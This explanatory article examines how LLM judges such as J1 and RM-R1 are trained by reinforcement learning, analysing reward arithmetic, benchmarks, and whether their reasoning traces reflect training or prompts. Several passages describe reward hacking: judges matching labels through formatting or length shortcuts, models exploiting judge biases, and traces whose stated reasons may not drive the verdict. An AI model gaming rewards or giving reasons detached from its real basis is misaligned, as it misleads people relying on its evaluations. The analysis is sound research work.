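# Reasoning traces of LLM judges trained by reinforcement learning: own criteria, own reference answers and self-correction

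## What is a judge trained by reinforcement learning, and what is its reasoning trace?

A large language model (LLM) that assesses other models' answers is called an LLM judge. It receives a user's prompt with one or more answers and outputs a verdict, either which of two answers is better or a score for a single answer. Many judges write out reasoning before the verdict, and this text is the reasoning trace. Since spring 2025, several research groups have improved such judges by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more probable.

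*Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a short trace from its judge, EvalPlanner. A user gave a sentence about a French pub called The Phoenix and asked for only two attributes, its name and type of eatery. Answer A gave both and added the location and price range, while Answer B gave only the two requested. The trace opens with a plan to check that the requested attributes are present, check their values and look for anything extra. The judge then works out its own reference answer, which lists the type as "French pub". Finally, it goes through both answers step by step, faults both for leaving out "French", and picks B because A includes attributes the user did not ask for.

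### What judges are for

Human raters are still the standard for open-ended answers, but they are slow and expensive, so developers let LLM judges do much of the grading. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), for example, four leading models used official marking rubrics to grade 23 models' answers to 74 questions from Brazilian examinations for aspiring magistrates. The four judges ranked the models almost identically, and grading one model with one judge cost four to six dollars.

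Judges also supply rewards. A model in training produces an answer, the judge scores it, and the score becomes the training signal. A judge used this way is called a generative reward model. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, also mention using judges to pick the best of several candidate answers after training, and *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) adds the labelling of training data. A biased judge distorts a ranking, but it does more damage when it supplies rewards, because the model in training can learn to exploit the bias. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, ranks this among the biggest risks of using judges to supply rewards.

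A pairwise judge compares two answers side by side and picks the better one. A pointwise judge scores one answer at a time, say from 0 to 10, so comparing two answers takes two separate runs. Pairwise judges have position bias, which means the verdict may change if the two answers are swapped. Pointwise judges avoid this bias because each run includes only one answer, but they can give both answers the same score, which leaves the comparison undecided.

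### Reward models with and without reasons

The older kind of reward model writes no text at all. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, a test set for reward models, describe the usual construction. Developers take a language model, replace its last layer, which normally predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs one number, and train it on pairs in which people preferred one answer to the other. If $r(x,y)$ is the number for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the model's probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 is

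$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Training adjusts the model so that preferred answers get higher numbers. The predicted probability that one answer is preferred over another depends only on the difference between their numbers. A difference of 0 gives each answer a 50% chance, and a difference of 1 gives the answer with the higher number a chance of about 73%.

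Such a scalar reward model can be accurate, but when it fails, its output doesn't show what went wrong. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one scored three explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct explanation, which calls the cat an illustration of quantum superposition, scored 4.48. The same sentence with "superposition" wrongly replaced by "entanglement" scored 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong sentence scored 4.66. The longer version may have scored highest because of its length, but this is a guess, since the model outputs only the scores.

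A generative reward model keeps the word-predicting layer and writes its assessment in ordinary language. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), who introduce the *RM-R1* family of judges trained by reinforcement learning, call scalar models opaque and say that written reasoning makes a judge more transparent. Whether it does depends on how the reasoning relates to the verdict, which a reader cannot tell from the text alone.

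### How judging becomes a task with a checkable answer

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs a rule that can mark an output right or wrong. In mathematics, the rule compares the final number with the known solution. No similar rule exists for the quality of a birthday speech, so trainers ask the judge only about pairs of answers for which they already have a label. Each training item has four parts: a prompt $x$, two answers $y_a$ and $y_b$, and a label $l$ that names the better answer. The judge reads the prompt and both answers, writes its reasoning trace and ends with a verdict $\hat{l}$. The rule checks whether $\hat{l} = l$.

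Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained *J1*, a judge from Meta, on pairs of answers that language models had generated so that the worse one was known in advance. About 17,000 of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For these, they used a method from *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024). A model first answers the user's instruction normally. It then writes a distorted instruction, "highly relevant but not semantically identical" to the original, and a good answer to that. The second answer is labelled the worse of the pair. For example, if a user asked for a two-line birthday greeting for a colleague, the distorted instruction might ask for a two-line farewell. The farewell could be well written, but it would not be what the user asked for.

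Another 5,000 or so prompts come from MATH, a set of competition problems with known solutions. A model attempted each problem several times, and an attempt with the right final answer was paired as the better answer with an attempt that got it wrong. Saha and colleagues, who assembled the data for EvalPlanner, give the exact counts as 17,588 and 4,141. J1's training includes every pair in both orders, so a judge that always chose the first answer would be right exactly half the time. The same pairs can train a pointwise judge, which scores the two answers separately and earns the reward if the better one gets the higher score.

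The MATH half of this data is more trustworthy than the WildChat half. A rule confirmed the final answers to the MATH problems, though not the working that led to them. The WildChat labels are based on the assumption that an answer to a different instruction is worse, which will usually be true, but no person checked it.

Labels from existing preference data create a different problem, because a judge can learn to match them through shortcuts. Chen and colleagues found that in roughly 30% of one widely used dataset, a certain formatting marker appeared in all of the worse answers and none of the better ones. A judge could have earned full reward on those examples by spotting the marker, whatever reasons it wrote down, so they removed the examples before training RM-R1.

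### From prompting to reinforcement learning

The first LLM judges had no special training. After GPT-4 came out in 2023, researchers described the grading task in a prompt and asked for an explanation before the score. Wolfe notes that this order tends to make the score more accurate.

*Self-Taught Evaluators*, published in August 2024, trained a judge on its own reasoning traces. The model wrote 15 judgments for each pair of responses. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues discarded those with the wrong verdict, kept one of the rest at random, trained the model to imitate the kept judgments, and repeated the process with the improved model. Over five rounds, the accuracy of Llama-3-70B-Instruct on RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 88.3%, with no human preference labels in the training data.

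EvalPlanner followed in January 2025. Its traces consist of a plan, which the model writes before it is given the answers to judge, and an execution of that plan. Saha and colleagues sampled five plans per prompt and eight executions per plan. They then paired traces that ended in the right verdict with traces that ended in the wrong one, and used direct preference optimisation to make the preferred trace in each pair more probable relative to the other. After two rounds of this training, the model scored 93.9% on RewardBench.

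In spring 2025, several groups moved to reinforcement learning with DeepSeek-GRM, JudgeLRM, RM-R1 and J1. These judges learned throughout training from fresh traces generated by their current version, whereas EvalPlanner had learned from two fixed batches. By 2026, reinforcement learning had become the mainstream way to train generative reward models, according to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The criterion for a good trace hardly changed. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, EvalPlanner and the main versions of J1 and RM-R1, a trace counts as good if its verdict is right.

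### One step of training, with numbers

Most of these judges learn by Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. A reinforcement learning method has to decide whether a reward is better or worse than expected. The older standard method, PPO, trains a second network of similar size to predict the expected reward. GRPO does without the second network. It samples a group of outputs for the same input and uses the group's average as the expectation. Each output $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets an advantage

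$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group. A positive advantage makes an output more probable in future, a negative one less.

J1's training samples five judgments per input. Suppose the label is A, three traces end in A, and two end in B. With a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.49. A judgment's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, so each right judgment gets 0.4/0.49 = +0.82 and each wrong one gets −0.6/0.49 = −1.22. RM-R1's training gives −1 instead of 0 for a wrong verdict, but that alone doesn't change the advantages. With rewards of 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, the distances from the mean and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages are still +0.82 and −1.22.

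The numbers depend on how hard the pair is. If all five verdicts are right, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from this input. If only one is right, it gets +2.00 and the other four get −0.50 each. Training therefore reinforces a right verdict most strongly on pairs the judge mostly gets wrong, where a right verdict is also most likely to be luck.

The update then goes through each trace token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). GRPO limits how far a single step can move any token's probability, and it usually adds a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Within one trace, however, every token has the same advantage. Suppose one of the three right judgments contains the sentence "Answer B gets the date wrong" when the date is right. That false sentence gets +0.82, the same as the verdict after it. An accurate observation in one of the two wrong judgments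 gets −1.22.

Over thousands of inputs, a kind of false reason that tends to lead to wrong verdicts will be penalized more often than rewarded, and training will make it rarer. But training acts on reasons only through the verdict, so a false reason that doesn't make the verdict less accurate can persist indefinitely. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that rewards each reasoning step separately. This variant requires a second model that can distinguish good steps from bad ones, and neither J1 nor RM-R1 uses it.

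Wang, Wang and colleagues argue that rewarding only the outcome suits mathematics far better than judging. A mathematical problem has countless possible answers, so bad reasoning seldom produces the right one, whereas a pairwise verdict has only two possible values and a random guess is right half the time. In one of their examples, the judge had to compare two accounts of the causes of the French Revolution. It called both factually correct and chose A for its better structure. A was the better answer, but the reason given in the human critique was that B contained historical errors. A reward based only on the verdict would give this judgment full marks, even though the judge missed those errors.

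### What the accuracy figures measure

Researchers compare judges mainly on sets of answer pairs with known labels, a few of which are used often. RewardBench contains 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, on ordinary chat, trickier chat, safety, and reasoning (mostly code, with some mathematics). RM-Bench contains 1,327 prompts on chat, safety, mathematics and code. Each prompt has a good and a bad answer, both written in three styles, from terse to long and heavily formatted, so that a judge cannot rely on style to pick the good one. JudgeBench contains 350 pairs of answers on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, and one is objectively right and the other objectively wrong. HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, contains 40,476 pairs of answers. For each pair, three to five people said which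 answer they preferred and explained why in a sentence or two.

High scores on RewardBench no longer mean much. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the top models exceed 95% and that the set contains superficial clues to which answer is better. In the mathematics part, the better answers put the result in a box and the worse ones put it after a heading. Models score about 20 points lower on average on the successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025).

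JudgeBench presents every pair of answers in both orders, so Whitehouse and colleagues report position-consistent accuracy, the share of pairs that the judge gets right both times. A judge that guessed at random each time would average 25%, and one that always picked the first answer would score zero. Before they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to produce the smaller J1, it was right on 67.4% of the pairs in one order and 42.3% in the other, but on only 32.3% in both.

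All these figures concern verdicts. Of the four sets, only HelpSteer3-Preference includes written human reasons that a judge's reasons can be compared with, and its usual accuracy score doesn't use them.

### Four meanings of "faithful"

Asking whether a trace is faithful can mean asking any of four questions, each of which needs a different test. One invented example can illustrate all four. A user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner. Answer A, a bulleted list, warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding and suggests asking a doctor about paracetamol. Answer B, a plain paragraph, says a few days of ibuprofen will do no harm. The label is A. Although Answer B contains no misspelling, the judge writes: "Answer A suggests an alternative. Answer B misspells ibuprofen. Answer A is better."

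A reason is sound if it is true of the answers and supports the verdict. Here the first reason is true and supports A, but the second is false, so the trace fails this test even though its verdict is right.

Another test is whether the judge's reasons match those of human experts. A pharmacist would prefer A because B's advice is dangerous, but the trace doesn't mention danger, so its reasons would not match even if B did misspell ibuprofen. The usual measure is rationale consistency, the share of the experts' stated reasons that also appear in the judge's list, which is zero here. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) uses a measure of this kind as a training reward and multiplies it by the reward for the verdict. The test can overlook good reasons because experts do not write down everything they notice. The annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, had only 10 to 50 words.

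Reading the trace cannot show whether the verdict causally depends on the reasons in it. To test this, one has to change the trace, for instance by attributing the suggested alternative to B and the misspelling to A, and let the judge continue from there to a verdict. If it still chooses A, the written reasons did not decide the verdict.

To test whether a trace includes what influenced the verdict, one can change the answers and have the judge write a new trace. Suppose the judge first chose answer A, and its trace didn't mention layout. If the judge chooses B once A's bullet points are removed, with every word kept, then layout influenced the first verdict and the trace omitted it.

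A trace can pass any one of these tests and fail another. If the judge had written "Answer B's advice could cause serious bleeding", the trace would have been sound and would have matched the pharmacist's reason, but the verdict might still have depended on the bullet points. Or the judge might really have relied on the imaginary misspelling, so that removing the sentence about it from the trace would change the verdict. The verdict would then depend on a false trace. A reward based only on the verdict is the same in all of these cases.

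## What do trained judges write, and does it come from training or from the prompt?

Judges trained by reinforcement learning tend to state what a good answer needs, work out an answer to compare the candidates with, and sometimes revise a first impression. Whitehouse and colleagues present these habits as something J1 learned in training. But J1's prompt already asks for most of them, and a model that follows instructions would show them without that training. Separating the two explanations requires comparing how often each habit occurs before and after training. The J1 and RM-R1 papers rely mainly on examples instead.

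### J1's training and results

Whitehouse and colleagues started from three existing models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct are ordinary chat models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, while Qwen3-32B already reasons at length before it answers. The judge is rewarded for a correct verdict. A further reward, meant to reduce position bias, is 1 only if the judge picks the better answer in both presentation orders. Neither reward depends on what the trace contains.

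The table gives average scores over five test sets: RewardBench, RM-Bench, JudgeBench, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) and FollowBenchEval. PPE has about 10,200 pairs with human preferences and 12,700 pairs on tasks with checkable answers. FollowBenchEval has 205 pairs that test whether a judge notices when an answer breaks one of several constraints, such as a word limit.

| Starting model | Before training | EvalPlanner | J1 |
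|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 48.3 | 56.2 | 61.9 |
| Llama, 70B | 64.3 | 73.2 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3, 32B | 77.3 | – | 80.8 |

EvalPlanner is the most useful comparison because it learned from the same pairs without reinforcement learning. J1 outscored it by 5.7 points at the smaller size and 1.8 at the larger. The 32B J1 judge, which learned to judge both pairs and single answers, also outscored the reasoning models OpenAI o3 (77.4) and DeepSeek-R1 (78.4). On the PPE pairs with checkable answers, its score rose from 66.5% to 76.8%, while DeepSeek-GRM, trained on ten times as many pairs, scored 59.8%. Whitehouse and colleagues report that J1 also outperforms Reward Reasoning Model, another 2025 judge trained by reinforcement learning.

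Training improves the judges' verdicts, most for the Llama models and least for Qwen3. It may have taught the Llama judges to reason about answers in a way that Qwen3 already could. However, Qwen3 also started from a much higher score and had less room to improve.

The published training curves track one property of the traces, their length. As the 8B judges trained, most of the pairwise judges settled at around 500 tokens and the pointwise judges at 300 to 400. Whitehouse and colleagues attribute the difference to pointwise judges having no second answer to compare. Length is a poor guide to content, though, because a judge could fill 500 tokens with criteria and a worked solution, or with a paraphrase of both answers.

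### What J1's prompt asks for

In the abstract of the conference version (ICLR 2026), Whitehouse and colleagues say that J1 develops four strategies: generating criteria, creating reference answers, correcting its own initial assessments and giving feedback on poor answers.

The main training prompt requests three of the four. It tells the judge to include in its reasoning "your evaluation criteria for a high-quality response", a detailed comparison and, "when helpful, a reference answer". It also tells the judge to explain how each answer meets the criteria or departs from them, which amounts to feedback. The pointwise prompt asks for more: criteria, a description of an ideal answer, a concrete example of one if possible, and then a comparison of the actual answer with that ideal.

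Self-correction is the only one of these behaviors missing from the prompts; none of them includes an instruction to review an assessment or check the verdict before committing to it. If J1 does this regularly, it is the best candidate for a behavior that training produced. The paper's claim about self-correction also became stronger between versions. The July 2025 version described a judge that re-evaluates the correctness of answers, which could mean only that it checks them carefully. The October 2025 abstract describes "iterative self-correction of initial assessments", which means that the judge revises its first assessments. The October version adds a 32B judge and many experiments, but its analysis of the traces is still qualitative, consisting of an opening figure that illustrates the patterns and three longer examples. It doesn't report the share of traces that contain each pattern,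 before or after training.

Whitehouse and colleagues trained two versions of the 8B judge, each with a different prompt. In the alternative prompt, they told the judge to write a plan and carry it out, as in EvalPlanner, with a reference answer "whenever appropriate". The two judges had almost the same average score, 61.8 with the main prompt and 62.1 with the planning prompt. The judge trained with the planning prompt scored 2.3 points higher on JudgeBench, which is eight pairs out of 350, and 1.6 points lower on RM-Bench.

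Differences of this size are probably noise. In another experiment in the same series, the developers penalized wrong verdicts instead of giving them 0, and the average fell from 61.8 to 60.4 and the FollowBenchEval score from 48.3 to 42.0. Under GRPO this change should not affect the advantages, just as with RM-R1's −1 for a wrong verdict. If everything else stayed the same, the average scores of two runs with effectively the same recipe can differ by more than a point.

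Whitehouse and colleagues conclude from the near-tie in accuracy that J1 is robust to the choice of prompt, which seems right for the verdicts. But they also observe that the traces differ, and that the main prompt tends to produce richer ones, with criteria, reference answers, re-evaluations and detailed comparisons. This is the only case in which they varied the prompt and held the training fixed. Both judges had the same starting model, training pairs and reward, so the difference in their traces presumably comes from the prompts. One possible explanation is that the plan prompt tells the judge to "only stick to the generated plan", which leaves little room for re-evaluation.

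Both prompts request criteria and allow for a reference answer, so the experiment can't show what J1 would write without those instructions. Whitehouse and colleagues' ICLR poster shows a third version that leaves out the request for criteria, comparison and reference answer. That version would suit the test, but it is probably the full prompt shortened to fit the poster, because it still instructs the judge to score by how well an answer "satisfies the criteria" without having mentioned any.

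### What the printed traces contain

Whitehouse and colleagues print three traces at length and call them representative.

In one trace, the problem is to add up the sums of all two-element subsets of {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. The judge sensibly produces its own reference answer by solving the problem before looking at either answer. Each number appears in five subsets and the six numbers add up to 21, so the total is 5 × 21 = 105. Answer A has 105 and Answer B doesn't, so the judge picks A and points to a faulty addition in B.

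Another trace concerns the area of an isosceles right triangle. The judge accepts Answer A's result of 13 and then checks Answer B line by line. B uses the hypotenuse as the base and one of the legs as the height. The judge writes "But wait" and notes that a leg is not the height for that base. It then finds that B also multiplied two square roots incorrectly.

The last is about the rules for equipment that protects electricians from arc flash, a kind of electrical explosion. The user asked only about qualified persons. The judge finds that Answer A covers the points mentioned, then writes another "But wait" and notes that A also discusses training other people, which the user didn't ask about. It ends up preferring B as more concise and closer to the request, without working out an answer of its own.

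Although the prompt demands criteria, the judge only mentions in passing that it needs to check correctness or see which answer is better explained. None of the three traces, as printed, lists standards and then applies them. The paper illustrates that pattern in its opening figure instead.

Self-correction is rarer than the word "wait" suggests. In the triangle trace the judge is objecting to a step in B's solution and has no earlier view of its own to correct. In the arc flash trace it does qualify a favourable first impression of A, though it never says that the impression was wrong. This matters for anyone who wants to count such patterns. A search for "wait" and similar words is the cheapest method, and it would find self-correction in two of these three traces, where a careful reader would find one mild case. (Whether second thoughts of this kind repair real errors is a separate matter.)

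The captions don't identify which J1 judge wrote the traces either. Regular reconsideration in a Llama judge's traces would be better evidence that the behavior comes from J1 training than the same behavior in a Qwen3 judge's, since Qwen3 was built to reason before answering and may well have reconsidered its answers before that training.

### How a reward for verdicts can spread a habit

It is quite possible for training to encourage habits that the reward ignores. Take an invented case. Before training, a judge solves the problem itself in 30% of its traces on mathematical pairs. When it does, its verdict is right 80% of the time, and otherwise 60%. Its overall accuracy is then

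$$0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.66$$

and the standard deviation of its rewards is about 0.47. With GRPO, a trace that contains a solution gets an average advantage of (0.80 − 0.66)/0.47 = +0.30, and a trace without one gets (0.60 − 0.66)/0.47 = −0.13. Solving the problem first becomes more common, although the reward depends only on the verdict.

The same arithmetic shows when this will not happen. If writing a solution made no difference to accuracy, both average advantages would be zero, and the habit could drift up or down. If the model never solved a problem in its samples, training would have nothing to reinforce. If the prompt alone already produced solutions in 98% of traces, training could add at most two percentage points, so finding solutions in nearly all of the trained judge's traces would tell a reader almost nothing about the effect of training.

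It is unknown how often J1's models wrote criteria and reference answers before training. They may have done so almost every time, because the prompt asked for them, or the 8B model may have followed the prompt badly and rarely written them. The three printed traces are compatible with both possibilities.

### RM-R1: instruction and imitation before reinforcement

RM-R1's prompt prescribes the whole procedure, which Chen and colleagues call a chain of rubrics, so the judge has less to discover. The judge first classifies the task as reasoning, such as mathematics or code, or as chat, which includes safety questions. For a reasoning task, it solves the question itself, puts its answer between solution tags and evaluates the two candidates against that answer. For a chat task, it writes criteria specific to the question, gives each a weight, justifies the choice and compares the candidates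 against the criteria. It also has to quote or summarise the candidates while evaluating them.

The judge then learns this format by imitation, before any reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write traces for about 8,700 training pairs, using the same prompt. About a quarter of the traces ended in the wrong verdict, mainly on the harder chat tasks. For those pairs, they gave OpenAI's o3 the prompt, the faulty trace and the correct verdict, and had it write a corrected trace. The model that became RM-R1 learned to reproduce the resulting traces.

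According to the paper's appendix, the teacher model was given the label only for the quarter of traces that were corrected, about 2,200. The main text seems to imply that it always had the label, because it describes this stage as asking a stronger model to justify the labelled answer. In the corrected traces, the teacher argued for a conclusion it already had, and the student learned to write such arguments as if the conclusion followed from them. These traces are concentrated in open-ended chat, where it is easiest to make a plausible case for either answer.

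Chen and colleagues write that they added the imitation stage because weaker models that rely on reinforcement learning alone often fail to find good criteria for chat tasks. This fits the arithmetic above, since reinforcement learning can't reinforce criteria that the model never samples. *Think-J* (Huang, He and Zhou, 2026) used the same order. It first gave its judge an initial ability to reason about answers with a small set of curated examples, and only then applied reinforcement learning. Judges trained this way already have their habits when reinforcement learning begins.

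After the imitation stage, RM-R1 was trained on about 64,000 more pairs, with seven sampled judgments for each. The 32B judge averages 81.2 over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, which tests helpfulness and harmlessness in 49 everyday scenarios. GPT-4o averages 77.7, and the best scalar reward model in the comparison averages 78.8. The 7B version of RM-R1 averages 73.9, compared with 64.3 for JudgeLRM, an earlier judge trained by reinforcement learning.

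### What the RM-R1 ablation separates

Chen and colleagues also built their recipe one step at a time, starting from Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct and measuring accuracy on RewardBench after each addition. This is the closest either project comes to comparing the effect of the prompt with that of training.

| Version | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
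| Reinforcement learning, plain prompt | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| Prompt also asks for criteria | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
| Prompt also sorts tasks | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| Imitation stage added (full RM-R1) | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

The plain prompt in the second row tells the judge to compare the two answers, give its evaluation and finish with a verdict. It mentions neither a solution nor the criteria that give the chain of rubrics its name. Training under this prompt raised the average by 3.7 points, two-thirds of the whole improvement of 5.6. On these figures, reinforcement learning produced most of the improvement without a prompt that asked for either. Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, which is true if the aim is to gain the last two points.

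In that second run, the judge's accuracy on reasoning tasks rose from 86.3% to 94.4%. It may have begun to solve the problems itself, but it may equally have learned to check the candidates' steps more closely, or to recognise signs of a wrong answer without writing them down. The paper reports the run's verdicts but not the content of its traces, so we can't tell which of these it learned.

The later steps are harder to interpret because the order of the last three rows could easily be due to chance. Asking for criteria added 0.6 points, sorting the tasks 0.7 and imitation another 0.6. Each average has a standard error of about 0.6 points, given the number of prompts in each RewardBench category. The error on the differences may be smaller because all versions judged the same prompts, but with only one figure for each version, we can't tell how much the results would vary between runs.

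The design also has two gaps. First, nobody reports the untrained model's scores with both the plain prompt and the prompt that asks for criteria, so the table shows what the criteria prompt adds when the model is trained with it, but not what it adds without training. Second, the appendix specifies the prompts for the trained versions but not for the untrained model, so the first step in the table, from the untrained model to a trained one, may combine the effect of training with a change of prompt.

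The rewards also complicate the comparison. Chen and colleagues explain in the appendix to the May 2025 version that the three runs without imitation earned a reward for correct format in addition to the reward for a right verdict. The full recipe dropped the format reward, so the last step both adds imitation and changes the rewards. Chen and colleagues don't specify whether "correct format" included the tags for criteria. If it did, the third and fourth versions earned reward for writing criteria whether or not the criteria helped.

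RewardBench is a poor test of how much written reasoning helps. Chen and colleagues trained another version of the 32B model on the full training data to output the verdict directly, with no reasoning. It scored 90.9 on RewardBench, half a point below RM-R1, but the gap was 3.7 points on RM-Bench (75.4 against 79.1) and 7.1 points on RMB (65.9 against 73.0). They did not run the step-by-step comparison on those two benchmarks, where the effect of asking for criteria might have been clearer or might have disappeared.

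### What reinforcement learning adds to imitation

The same experiments include the model after imitation but before reinforcement learning. It averaged 79.2 over the three benchmarks, against 81.2 for the finished judge. So reinforcement learning added about two points to RM-R1, which already wrote criteria and solutions in the required format after imitation.

Chen and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why there should be a gain. Suppose a judge can follow a robust feature, such as correctness, or a trivial one, such as length, and that the two usually point to the same answer. Traces selected for imitation are mostly successful ones, and in those the two features will disagree less often than in the world at large. If they disagree in a share $\varepsilon$ of the selected traces, the chance that $N$ traces contain no disagreement at all is

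$$(1-\varepsilon)^N$$

With $\varepsilon$ at one in 10,000 and 8,700 traces, this is about 42%. In that event, the student cannot learn from the data to prefer correctness to length. Reinforcement learning uses many more cases, including the ones where the shortcut fails, and each failure lowers the reward.

The argument is sound, but it only partly fits RM-R1. It assumes that developers discard unsuccessful traces, whereas RM-R1's developers had o3 rewrite them. The hard cases, where a shortcut is most likely to mislead, therefore stayed in the data. The argument is also about what the verdict is based on, not what the judge writes. A judge could switch from judging by length to judging by correctness without changing the form of its traces.

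Chen and colleagues report how the output length of a 14B model changed during training. Without the imitation stage, outputs grew steadily from about 500 tokens towards 650, which Chen and colleagues interpret as the model gradually learning to reason. Near the end, training became unstable and the reward dropped sharply. With the imitation stage, outputs started longer, at around 800 tokens, then became shorter before growing again, while the reward rose smoothly.

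The growth in trace length without imitation is the more suggestive result, since no teacher had supplied longer traces to copy. But it is weaker evidence because it is unclear which prompt was used. In the ablation, "cold start" alone refers to the run whose prompt asked for no criteria. Yet Chen and colleagues use the same label for a trace about sickle-cell disease that puts the task type, weights and justification in the proper tags, a format the model is unlikely to have invented. The growing traces may therefore have been responses to either the plain prompt or the one that prescribes all these elements.

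In that trace, a judge that had skipped the imitation stage still produced criteria in the full format, so it is fairly clear that the prompt and reinforcement learning together can produce at least the format. Chen and colleagues attribute the quality of the criteria to imitation, based on this one comparison.

### The same judge, before and after, under a plain prompt

One part of the RM-R1 project comes close to an experiment that would settle whether what trained judges write comes from training or from the prompt. Besides the judges built on Qwen-2.5, Chen and colleagues trained three from versions of Qwen that DeepSeek had already trained to reason at length, using 800,000 examples. These three skipped the imitation stage, and their very short prompt tells them to evaluate the two answers impartially and end with a verdict in a set format. The prompt doesn't mention rubrics, although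 the paper's caption calls it a chain of rubrics.

| Does the prompt ask the judge to... | J1, main prompt | J1, plan prompt | RM-R1 on Qwen-2.5 | RM-R1 on DeepSeek's models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| state criteria? | Yes | Yes, as a plan | Yes, for chat tasks | No |
| work out its own answer? | When helpful | When appropriate | Yes, for reasoning tasks | No |
| reconsider an assessment? | No | No | No | No |

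At 32B, the judge with the short prompt averages 81.5 over the three benchmarks, and the judge with detailed instructions averages 81.2. The short-prompt judge scores higher on RM-Bench, which has a good deal of mathematics and code, and lower on RMB. The starting models differ too much for a fair comparison of the prompts, but the result shows that a judge can reach this level of accuracy without instructions to write criteria or solve the problem. It is not reported whether the short-prompt judge does these things anyway.

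A small experiment could test whether these features come from training or from the prompt. The trained judges and the models they started from are public. One could give both the same few hundred pairs of answers with the same short prompt, and sample several traces for each pair. Readers who don't know which model wrote a trace would then mark whether it states criteria before assessing the answers, whether it contains a complete solution, and whether it reverses an earlier assessment. Reversals need a strict definition, because the word "wait" doesn't always mark one. Longer traces are more likely to contain any of these features, so the counts should be compared at similar lengths as well as overall.

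DeepSeek's models already reasoned at length and may have habitually checked their own work before being trained to judge. The experiment therefore also needs an ordinary chat model, such as the Llama models behind J1 or the Qwen-2.5 model from the ablation, trained and tested under the plain prompt. Repeating the test with a prompt that asks for criteria and a reference answer would supply the missing condition.

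If a habit is as common before training as after it under both prompts, it came with the starting model. If it becomes more common under the plain prompt, training produced or strengthened it, and J1's claim that its judge learned the habit is correct. If it becomes more common only when the prompt asks for it, training has mainly taught the judge to follow its prompt.

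## Do the criteria a judge writes for itself improve its verdicts?

Chen and colleagues illustrate the value of good criteria with two traces that judge the same pair of answers on sickle-cell disease. One judge, which had skipped the imitation stage, weighed relevance, comprehensiveness and clarity and picked answer A. The finished RM-R1 put accuracy first and picked answer B. They present the second trace as better.

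One chosen case can show that two judges' criteria differ in a way that fits their verdicts, but not that the criteria caused the verdicts. The two judges had different training, so the finished RM-R1 may simply have been better at spotting medical errors. RM-R1 also writes its criteria after seeing both answers, so it may have favored B first and then listed the criterion on which B does best.

A better test keeps the judge and the answers the same and changes only the criteria. Several groups ran such tests in 2026 and found that changing the criteria can shift a judge's accuracy by 20 points or more, but that the criteria models write for themselves improve accuracy little on average and sometimes lower it.

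### The same judge with good and bad criteria

*C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) tests judges that closely resemble J1 and RM-R1. They are two 8-billion-parameter models, Tulu3-8B-SFT and Qwen3-8B, trained with GRPO on 5,000 preference pairs to reason before giving a verdict. The criteria are self-written only in a loose sense, because each judge's starting model wrote them in a separate step, before the GRPO training, and the judge then received them as input. Each set of criteria has a short explanation and a checklist of yes/no questions.

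The test pairs come from the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer is the more polished one. Kawabata and Sugawara first gave the judge one randomly sampled checklist $r$ per pair and measured how far it moved the probability of the right verdict $l$:

$$\Delta = p(l \mid c, r) - p(l \mid c)$$

Here $c$ stands for the prompt and the two answers. For both judges, most values of $\Delta$ were close to zero. Among the larger shifts, Tulu3 had clearly more harmful than helpful ones, while Qwen3 had roughly equal numbers of each.

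This result could mean that the judges ignore criteria or that the criteria are too poor to help. To find out which, Kawabata and Sugawara sampled five checklists per pair and had GPT-5 score their quality. They then took 300 pairs that had at least one good and one bad checklist, and measured the judges' accuracy with each.

| Criteria given to the judge | Tulu3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 61.0 |
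| Random | 48.3 | 62.4 |
| Good | 58.5 | 74.7 |
| Bad | 39.6 | 49.3 |

Without criteria, the Tulu3 judge did no better than chance on these pairs, and with bad criteria it did much worse than chance. With 300 pairs, each figure has a standard error of almost three points, so the small differences between no criteria and random criteria could easily be sampling noise. The figures for random criteria are close to the midpoints between those for good and bad criteria, about 49 and 62, which suggests that help and harm roughly cancel out on these pairs.

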